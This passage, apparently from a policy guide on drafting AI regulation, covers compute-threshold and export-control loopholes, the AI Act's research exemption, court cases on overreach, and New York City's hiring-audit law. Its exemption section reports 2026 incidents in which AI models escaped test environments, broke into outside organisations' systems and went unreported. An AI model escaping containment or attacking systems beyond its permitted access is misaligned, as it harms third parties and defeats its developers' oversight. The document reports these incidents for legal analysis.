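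The definition of "linked" is the obvious place to look for the next loophole. It covers facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. This is ordinary legal advice, but someone trying to evade the rule would start with the same questions.

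Suppose a Chinese company rents 11 million units at each of three unconnected data centres. It has 33 million in total, but no site exceeds the threshold. If it wants to train one large model across all three, it will probably have to connect them, which would make them "linked". If it only wants to run a finished model for its customers, each site can work alone. BIS is worried about both training and running advanced models, but the threshold seems to restrict training more effectively. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS still has some time to reconsider the wording.

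BIS also wrote a control that doesn't depend on counting chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. Smugglers can switch to a country that isn't on the list, but the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to it.

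### Thresholds that fail without anyone cheating

A numerical threshold can also stop working because the technology changes. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, both use training computation as a stand-in for danger. The AI Act presumes that a *general-purpose model*, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

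Better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. A new model may therefore stay below California's computation threshold yet match an older model that crossed it. This could happen through ordinary engineering, without the developer trying to evade the law.

The developer might still come under SB 53, which covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover a capable model below the threshold.

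A developer could try to stay below a compute threshold by stopping the main training run early and calling the rest of the work fine-tuning. Both laws address this. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that SB 53 adds the computation from retraining to the total. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its articles, count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. But they refer to work done before deployment, so a developer that released a model early and kept training it might argue that the later work doesn't count.

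The AI Act also lets the Commission amend the threshold, as *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its size, training data, test results and reach in the EU market. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The threshold therefore mostly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to act first, which makes an outdated threshold less harmful. The provider of a capable model below the threshold must still meet the Act's basic duties, such as documentation, but escapes the extra duties for systemic risk until the Commission designates the model.

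### Exemptions: when does research end?

The AI Act exempts research, and accidents in 2026 have led to a dispute over the exemption's scope. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by guessing credentials.

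The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office had judged the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

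*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the two provisions that matter most. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is on the market or in service. Huxiu points to another obstacle in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release.

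The lawyer Barry Scannell reads the Act narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him telling Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it a stretch to claim that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed by Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act is hard to apply here because it is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. These models had harmed outsiders before any company had put them on the market.

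The Commission reads the Act more broadly, but its representatives have described that reading differently. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. But the Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run". Under that reading, a company could break the law by preparing badly for a test, even if nothing escaped. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

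Some lawyers think the Act can reach models that companies use only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope, and notes that OpenAI gave an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The word "sole" in Article 2(6) may help the Commission apply the Act to such models. Pistillo describes how AI companies use unreleased models in their legal and personnel departments as well as in research, and it is hard to argue that a model that drafts contracts exists solely for science. But Article 2(8) has no such word, and Pistillo treats the whole question as open.

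Scannell seems to have the better argument on the wording of Article 2(8). Its exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its models to break into Hugging Face. The Commission's case is stronger on the exemption's purpose, since lawmakers presumably exempted testing because they expected it to stay inside the laboratory, though they did foresee that some tests would not.

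Asking who controls when the exemption ends would have revealed the problem. The company decides whether to put a model on the market or into service, so a company that never planned to release its strongest model could keep calling it research for years. An escape happens without any decision, so it doesn't fit either event. The official's alternative, an effect on the EU market, is too broad, because an overzealous enforcer could find such an effect whenever a university's experiment touched a European company's server.

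Some American states have chosen earlier events to trigger legal duties. Pistillo notes that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law expressly mentions development, but the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin with deployment.

### Self-assessment: Article 6(3)

The AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. The system must pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, and must meet at least one of four conditions:

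- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The one firm limit is that a system always counts as high-risk if it *profiles* people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or their reliability.

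A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could call the ranking "preparatory" because a manager makes the final choice. The claim would probably fail if anyone examined it, since ranking people by their likely performance is profiling. But the company is the first to decide whether its software is exempt, and calling it exempt would save the cost of complying with the high-risk rules.

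The Act has some protection against this. A provider that considers its system exempt must write down its reasons before selling the system, and give them to the national authorities on request. The provider must also enter the system in a public EU database, so that the authorities know whom to ask. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

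The Commission's omnibus proposal kept the exemption and its four conditions but would have removed this duty to register. Companies would still have had their written reasons on file, but regulators would have had no list of those companies. A provider acting in bad faith would therefore have been less likely to be caught, though the fine would have stayed the same.

Regulators still have good reasons to use self-assessment. No authority could examine every hiring tool or credit model before a company sold it, and a provider often understands its system best. Some wrong classifications will also be honest mistakes, because studies show that careful people disagree about which risk category a system belongs in. New York City's law on hiring algorithms likewise left employers to judge whether it covered their software.

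A drafter who keeps self-assessment therefore needs someone outside the company who would notice a wrong answer. A different part of the AI Act also relies on companies to report on themselves. It required OpenAI to report an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not report it. That incident at least involved an outside organisation with its own records. A job applicant ranked last by a program could not know that the vendor had declared the program exempt, unless the vendor had to publish that declaration.

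## How AI rules have been stretched or over-applied

A drafter can look for loopholes by imagining someone who wants to escape the rule. Overreach is harder to imagine, because the person who causes it often believes they are applying the rule correctly. It is also easy to exaggerate. Opponents of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier AI, warned that it would lead to prosecutions, but the governor vetoed it, so nobody could check whether they were right. Disputes in which somebody used a rule, or had good reason to fear its use, are better evidence of which wording is dangerous.

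Courts have ruled on four disputes. One involved California election laws written with AI in mind. In the other three, workers, a regulator and a government department relied on older laws about biometric data, privacy and government purchasing. The drafters of those older laws could not have tested them on a chatbot, but they could have asked how broadly their general wording would apply.

Not all of these disputes prove overreach. If a court strikes down a law for covering too much, or the legislature rewrites it, that is fairly good evidence that the wording went too far. When courts reach different results, or rule on a side issue, the dispute may still be mostly about policy.

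### California's election deepfakes

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, a ban on certain deceptive election material. According to the official digest quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the ban applied to anyone who knowingly distributed such material "with malice" within 120 days before an election and, in some cases, up to 60 days after it. The law covered digitally altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. One clause banned false depictions of a candidate that were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Satire was legal only with a label saying it had been manipulated.

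In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers, reports that Newsom called the video illegal under the new laws. The lawyers sued minutes after Newsom signed, before anyone could enforce the law against Kohls.

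Judge John Mendez ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs in August 2025. In his order, *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court, E.D. California, 2025), he accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and he mentioned robocalls, supposedly from Joe Biden, that encouraged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he objected to how much else the law covered.

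California argued that the law did not cover parody because nobody would mistake it for an authentic record. But the state had argued earlier that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, and at the later hearing its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered that video. Mendez treated this as a sign that the law was too vague, since ordinary users had little chance of applying a definition that the state's own lawyer could not apply to the most famous example. He also thought the test of harm was too subjective. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so whether it harmed the candidate would depend on who saw it.

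The satire exemption did not help much because it required a label so large that it would have filled the whole screen on many videos, which Mendez said "would kill the joke". The state suggested that he strike out only the size requirement. He replied that the remaining duty to label satire would single out comedians, since people who made fakes to deceive would not have to label them.

AB 2839 also let anyone who received the material sue, even over a repost. Defamation law generally reserves that right for the person harmed. A drafter who gives every recipient the right to sue should expect some lawsuits to come from the defendant's political opponents.

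Mendez listed narrower laws that might survive. California could ban only false statements about matters such as when, where and how to vote, require that the material actually interfere with voting, or let only harmed candidates sue. The first option would reopen a loophole, since it would probably miss the New Hampshire calls if they urged people to stay at home without misinforming them about voting procedure.

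His order protects only the named plaintiffs. Another satirist could cite it, but would have to go to court for the same protection.

A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users had reported. Mendez struck it down in the same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), but for a different reason. *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), explains that the ruling rested on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. WLF filed a brief on the platforms' side when California appealed. AB 2655 failed because federal law left the state no room to act, which is a different fault from overreach.

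### Counting fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get people's consent before collecting or sharing their fingerprints or face scans. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had employees scan a fingerprint to use its computers. Latrina Cothron, an employee, sued the company for not getting her consent.

In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that a new claim arose with every scan and every transmission to another company, not only with the first. A federal appeals court had asked it to decide the question.

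The answer mattered because the act set damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional one. White Castle estimated that a claim on behalf of 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker, according to Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*. The company argued that the legislature could not have intended this "annihilative liability".

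The majority replied that the legislature should deal with excessive damages. It also described the damages as discretionary, so a trial judge could award less, according to Sidley's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Update* (2023). Nixon Peabody's *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection* (2023) adds that the majority encouraged legislators to make their intent clear.

The majority read the words in an ordinary way, and White Castle could not explain how its system could work without collecting a fingerprint each time. The problem was that a penalty reasonable for a single event was multiplied by the number of collections. When the court refused to rehear the case, three judges dissented, arguing that the legislature never meant litigants to use the threat of enormous damages to extract settlements (extract in WLF, 2023).

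In August 2024 Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that repeatedly taking the same identifier from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation. Recovery is $1,000 per person for negligence and up to $5,000 for intentional violations, according to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*. White Castle's 9,500 workers could therefore recover $9.5 million at the lower rate or $47.5 million at the higher one. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to cases already pending because it changed the remedy but not the standards of conduct, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

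The amendment is strong evidence that legislators in 2024 did not want damages on this scale, although it can't prove what their predecessors intended. Its drawback is that once a company has scanned a worker without consent, further scans of the same kind don't increase what it owes, so a company that cares only about legal penalties would have little financial reason to stop.

The word "possess" has limited the reach of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023) summarises a claim against Apple over face and fingerprint recognition on its devices. The claim failed because the data stayed on users' devices, outside Apple's control, so Apple did not "possess" it.

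### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy acted against ChatGPT under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which dates from 2016. The Italian regulator, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April, subject to conditions.

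In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not informed people properly, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also faulted OpenAI for failing to report a data breach and failing to run a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023. As an extra penalty, OpenAI had to pay for a six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online.

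OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, and the Court of Rome decided the case on the first alone. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main base in one EU country deals with that country's regulator about data processing that affects several countries. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no base in the EU, so each national regulator could act. The Garante began formal proceedings less than three weeks before the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024.

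The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by then, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. But the GDPR doesn't say what happens when a company acquires an EU base halfway through a case. The judge turned to a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a pending case should move to the new lead regulator unless there was already a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion was "mainly" about continuing breaches, and the judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision and left the other nine grounds undecided.

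The court found that the wrong regulator had acted, not that the Garante had misapplied privacy law to AI training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary published before the court gave its reasons, questions the size of the fine but considers the underlying breaches hard to contest.

The ruling may also have created a loophole. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis by legal scholars, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there, and if Ireland can't, nobody can. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU base that a dozen regulators are investigating. DeepSeek could defeat every pending case by having a new EU office recognised a month before the first fine.

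The judge would presumably answer that Ireland takes over such cases, and she noted that other regulators had already sent Ireland their files on OpenAI. The scholars themselves call the law unsettled. A sentence in the GDPR specifying which date counts could have prevented the dispute.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most contested of the four cases involves a government purchasing law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets US agencies exclude products that pose a supply chain risk. Congress passed it amid worries about Chinese and Russian technology in government systems, but defined the risk more broadly to include the chance that any person might manipulate a product's design to disrupt its use.

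Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th. Five days later Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

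Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the designation's restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A month earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk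 designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that a supplier that objects to some uses of its software, and controls the next update, could prevent the software from carrying out an order. It would matter little to a commander whether the supplier was a foreign spy or an American company acting on principle. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else. The designation also restricted contractors, and it came within a week of a failed negotiation, which makes it look like an attempt to pressure Anthropic.

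The two rulings concern different laws, so both could be right. As the appeals court read the 2018 act, the government used the power lawfully, even if few people in Congress had pictured this use. A drafter who wanted to rule it out could have required evidence of hostile intent or a foreign connection. That requirement would also have stopped the government from excluding a careless or unreliable American supplier under the act.

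### Vagueness and overbreadth

American courts have two doctrines that limit overreach. Under the *vagueness* doctrine, a law is invalid if people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it gives enforcers so little guidance that they can pick their targets. Under the *overbreadth* doctrine, which applies mainly to laws on speech, a court may strike down an entire law if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may lawfully restrict. People can bring an overbreadth challenge even if their own speech wasn't protected, because those who stay silent for fear of breaking the law are unlikely to sue.

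Mendez found AB 2839 vague. He judged its breadth mostly under *strict scrutiny*, the test for laws that single out speech by its subject or viewpoint. To pass, a law must be the least restrictive way of achieving the state's purpose. He added that the law's unconstitutional applications would regularly outweigh its constitutional ones.

Plaintiffs have found it harder to challenge whole laws since the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024, because a court must now work out everything a law covers and weigh its lawful applications against the unlawful ones. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants in NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) describes Ninth Circuit judges raising this burden at a hearing two weeks later. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed a win by NetChoice, a trade association, against California's law on children's use of the internet. Bloomberg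 Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports that the judges could not say "on the record before us" that the duty to estimate children's ages was invalid on its face.

Neither doctrine would have helped White Castle much, because the word "collect" is clear enough and scanning a finger isn't speech. The company suggested that the damages might be unconstitutional, but the majority left the problem to the legislature. OpenAI avoided its fine because of a rule about jurisdiction, and would probably have had to argue the substance of the case if its Irish office had gained recognition a year later. Whether courts correct a drafter's overreach therefore depends partly on luck.

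### Settlements and cautious compliance

A company facing very large damages may settle even a claim it would probably win. At White Castle's estimate of its exposure, a one per cent chance of losing would mean an expected loss of $170 million, so paying tens of millions to settle could make sense. The settlement would leave the broad reading of the law untested, and the next claimant could use that reading again.

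Companies also change their behaviour without a lawsuit. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks of Italy's 2023 ban. In June 2024 Meta agreed with the Irish regulator to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. X, by contrast, permanently stopped using such posts to train its Grok chatbot after the same regulator went to court.

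The commentary treats these as examples of regulation that worked, and they may well be, since people got clearer information and more control over their data. But none of the companies acted because of a final ruling that the law required the change, so it is hard to tell whether the regulators were enforcing the GDPR or stretching it. Once the companies had reached agreements with the regulators, they had little reason to find out.

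Over-removal by platforms is even harder to observe. Under a law like AB 2655, a platform risks a lawsuit if it leaves a deepfake online but loses almost nothing by deleting a parody, because the person who made the parody usually has no legal claim against it. These incentives make over-removal likely, but there is little evidence of it from California. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports the plaintiffs' argument that AB 2655 leads platforms such as Rumble to censor too much, but the plaintiffs had an obvious interest in saying so, and the summary gives no figures. Drafters would learn more by asking a platform's moderators, before adoption, which of fifty sample posts they would delete.

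### Questions to ask of each clause

The medical chatbot clause would need several changes to pass the following checks. It helps if drafters write down their answers separately before discussing them, because two people can agree on a phrase while imagining different cases.

- **Does the clause cover the best-known borderline case?** For AB 2839 this was the Harris video. For the chatbot clause it might be "call an ambulance". If the drafters disagree about the answer, they need to fix the definition before anyone else has to apply it.
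- **Would a political opponent apply the test in the same way?** "Likely to harm a candidate's prospects" invites a partisan answer. "Gives the wrong date for the election" mostly doesn't.
- **What counts as one violation?** The drafter should multiply the penalty by the number of times an ordinary company would do the thing in a year. A fine of $1,000 for each unapproved medical answer sounds modest. If 270,000 users each received one such answer a month, the company would owe $3.24 billion a year.
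- **Who can bring a case, and must they have suffered any harm?** A right to sue that belongs to everyone will attract competitors, campaigners and people looking for a settlement.
- **What else might the official who holds this power want from the company?** An official who is also negotiating a contract with a company could use a safety power as leverage. The drafter could require a second official to approve its use, or written evidence of the specific danger.
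- **What if the facts change during a case?** A company may move, sell the product or open a foreign office. The clause should fix the date that decides who has jurisdiction.
- **Can people use the exemption without spoiling what it protects?** Satirists could not use a label that covered the screen. A chatbot company could not make much use of an emergency exemption if it had to have a doctor confirm each emergency first.
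- **What would a cautious company stop doing?** The drafter should compare what the company loses by wrongly allowing something with what it loses by wrongly refusing it. If the first is a large fine and the second is nothing, the company will refuse too much, however carefully the drafter has worded the definition.

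## Predicting compliance and enforcement: New York City's hiring-algorithm law

A rule with no loopholes will still fail if companies find it cheaper to ignore than to obey. Drafters can estimate this risk before adoption by asking what compliance costs, who would notice a violation and what would happen to the violator. New York City's law on hiring software shows how much they can predict this way. Its text, its penalties and critics' objections were public before it took effect in July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since recorded what employers and the city did.

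### The Table of Eleven

In 1994 the Dutch Ministry of Justice was looking for a way to monitor how well people obeyed its laws and to find out why they broke them. The list of reasons became the Table of Eleven, which Dick Ruimschotel developed with the ministry. The ministry's guide to the method, *De ‘Tafel van elf’, een veelzijdig instrument* (2004), explains that officials can use it on draft laws as well as existing ones. One version, a checklist of yes-or-no questions, helped legislators with a compulsory test of whether new rules were feasible and enforceable.

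Five of the factors concern *spontaneous compliance*, meaning what people would do if the government never checked:

1. **Knowledge:** do people know the rule and understand it?
2. **Costs and benefits:** leaving penalties aside, what do they gain or lose by obeying?
3. **Acceptance:** do they find the policy and its details reasonable?
4. **Respect for authority:** do they generally do what the government asks?
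5. **Non-government control:** would colleagues, competitors or professional bodies notice a violation and object?

The other six concern enforcement:

6. **Reporting:** would someone who noticed a violation tell the authorities?
7. **Inspection:** how likely is an official check?
8. **Detection:** would a check find the violation?
9. **Selectivity:** do inspectors concentrate on likely violators?
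10. **Sanction:** would a proven violation lead to a penalty?
11. **Severity:** how much would the penalty hurt, including any damage to reputation?

Most of the enforcement factors depend on what people believe. The ministry suggests publicising the real inspection rate when companies underestimate how often inspections happen.

To score a draft, the drafter picks one group of people and one or more *core violations*, which would defeat the law's purpose if they became common. Experts then judge whether each factor encourages obedience or violation, and the drafter looks for ways to strengthen the weak ones. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because one strong factor can outweigh many weak ones. By the guide's rule of thumb, a fifth of the factors explain four fifths of behaviour. According to the guide, the table is also not well suited to calculation because nobody can measure how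 much each factor matters.

A companion exercise divides the group into people who don't know the rule, people who would obey or break it whatever the consequences, and people who, like Holmes's bad man, weigh the consequences before deciding.

Parker and Nielsen, in *Compliance*, expanded the table to fourteen questions. They added the company's business model and its capacity to comply, and separated respect for the regulator from respect for the law. Their point about capacity is especially useful for AI rules. Money and expertise help a company obey a rule, but they also help it game the rule or fight the regulator. A drafter therefore shouldn't assume that a company with a large legal department will comply.

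### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

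The audit compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and races. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through a screening. The women's rate of 40% divided by the men's rate of 50% gives an *impact ratio* of 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish the audit and keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited it. The law relies on publicity to make employers choose fairer tools, so the main violation is using a covered tool without publishing an audit.

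### How the final rules narrowed the law

The phrase "substantially assist" could cover any score that a recruiter glanced at before making a decision. The department's rules limit it to three situations:

- the employer relies only on the tool's output;
- the employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

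An earlier draft, which Proskauer's *New proposed rules on New York City law* describes, also covered using the output to "modify" such a conclusion, but the final rules dropped that word. After its second round of consultation, the department widened the separate definition of machine learning and similar techniques, so not every change favored employers.

The narrowing sensibly spared employers who barely used a tool from paying for an audit, and gave others a reason to rely less on software. But it also gave employers an easy way to avoid the audit. An employer could weight the software's score at 30%, and a recruiter's reading of the CV and an interview at 35% each. The score would then count for less than either of the other criteria, so the employer would need no audit unless it used the score to overrule somebody.

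In April, before the law took effect, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) told clients that the definition appeared to permit unaudited use outside the three situations. Two employers could therefore use identical software but have different duties, depending on weights that each set for itself and applicants could not see.

### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

Five months after the law took effect, few employers seemed to be publishing audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York.

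The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may not have heard of the law. Others may have decided that it didn't cover them, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Some may have finished an audit without publishing it, sent their notices by email, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was supposed to have one, a problem the researchers call *null compliance*.

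The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audit reports that the researchers had missed, and one said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools failed the rule, and several said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. An unfavourable audit could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, so withholding it may have been safer than publishing it as the city required. The study could not prove that withheld audits explained the good results.

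Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found less flattering results in a later and larger collection. *Auditing the Audits* covers all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of those audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so this comparison can't be used to calculate a violation rate either.

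A published audit didn't necessarily reveal much about the tool. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little data from real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, and others in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. A bad-faith reader could use such data to produce a reassuring audit of a tool that discriminates. Test data appeared in only 16% of reports, but 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all those applicants had belonged to the group whose impact ratio was being calculated, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this assumption is extreme, and under a milder one the figure fell to 28%.

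### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

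The department could have consulted the city's technology office and used the formal workbook it had for such reviews, but it did neither. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. It also reports that the department took the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits, so employers that had published nothing were left out. Good inspectors try to check likely violators more often than other companies, but this review did the opposite.

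The 17 problems are only potential, and the department declined to investigate them all. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak defence because, under null compliance, the law gives the public little chance to produce any. Limited resources are a better excuse, though the drafters could have asked about the department's budget before relying on it to enforce the law.

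The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints but rejected a system for finding violators without waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* had reported that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller found that it had this power but rarely used it, so on either account, employers that disclosed nothing had little reason to expect an investigation.

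### Would a calculating employer pay for an audit?

Holmes's bad man would compare the cost of an audit with the expected fine for skipping it, which is the chance of a penalty in a given year multiplied by its size.

Suppose an employer uses a covered tool every day, has published no audit and has never broken this law before. An audit would cost $20,000 a year. There is a 10% chance that an applicant will phone the city to complain during the year, and a 50% chance that the department will prove the violation and impose a fine if it receives the complaint. These three figures are invented. The Comptroller's test calls suggest a 25% chance that the complaint will reach the department. The chance of a fine is therefore 10% × 25% × 50%, or 1.25%.

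The size of the fine depends on how the city counts violations. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

| What the city charges for a year's use | Total fine | Expected fine at a 1.25% chance | Chance of a fine at which the audit becomes cheaper |
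|---|---|---|---|
| One day at $375 | $375 | $5 | None |
| Every day at $375 | $136,875 | $1,711 | 14.6% |
| Every day at $1,500 | $547,500 | $6,844 | 3.7% |

In all three cases, the employer saves money by skipping the audit. The last row uses the yearly maximum that *Null Compliance* gives, but a first-time violator would probably pay less, because the schedule's higher rates seem to apply only to employers with a finding or settlement against them in the previous two years. The law may require at least $500 for each day after the first, which would raise the middle row's total to $182,375, but skipping the audit would still save money.

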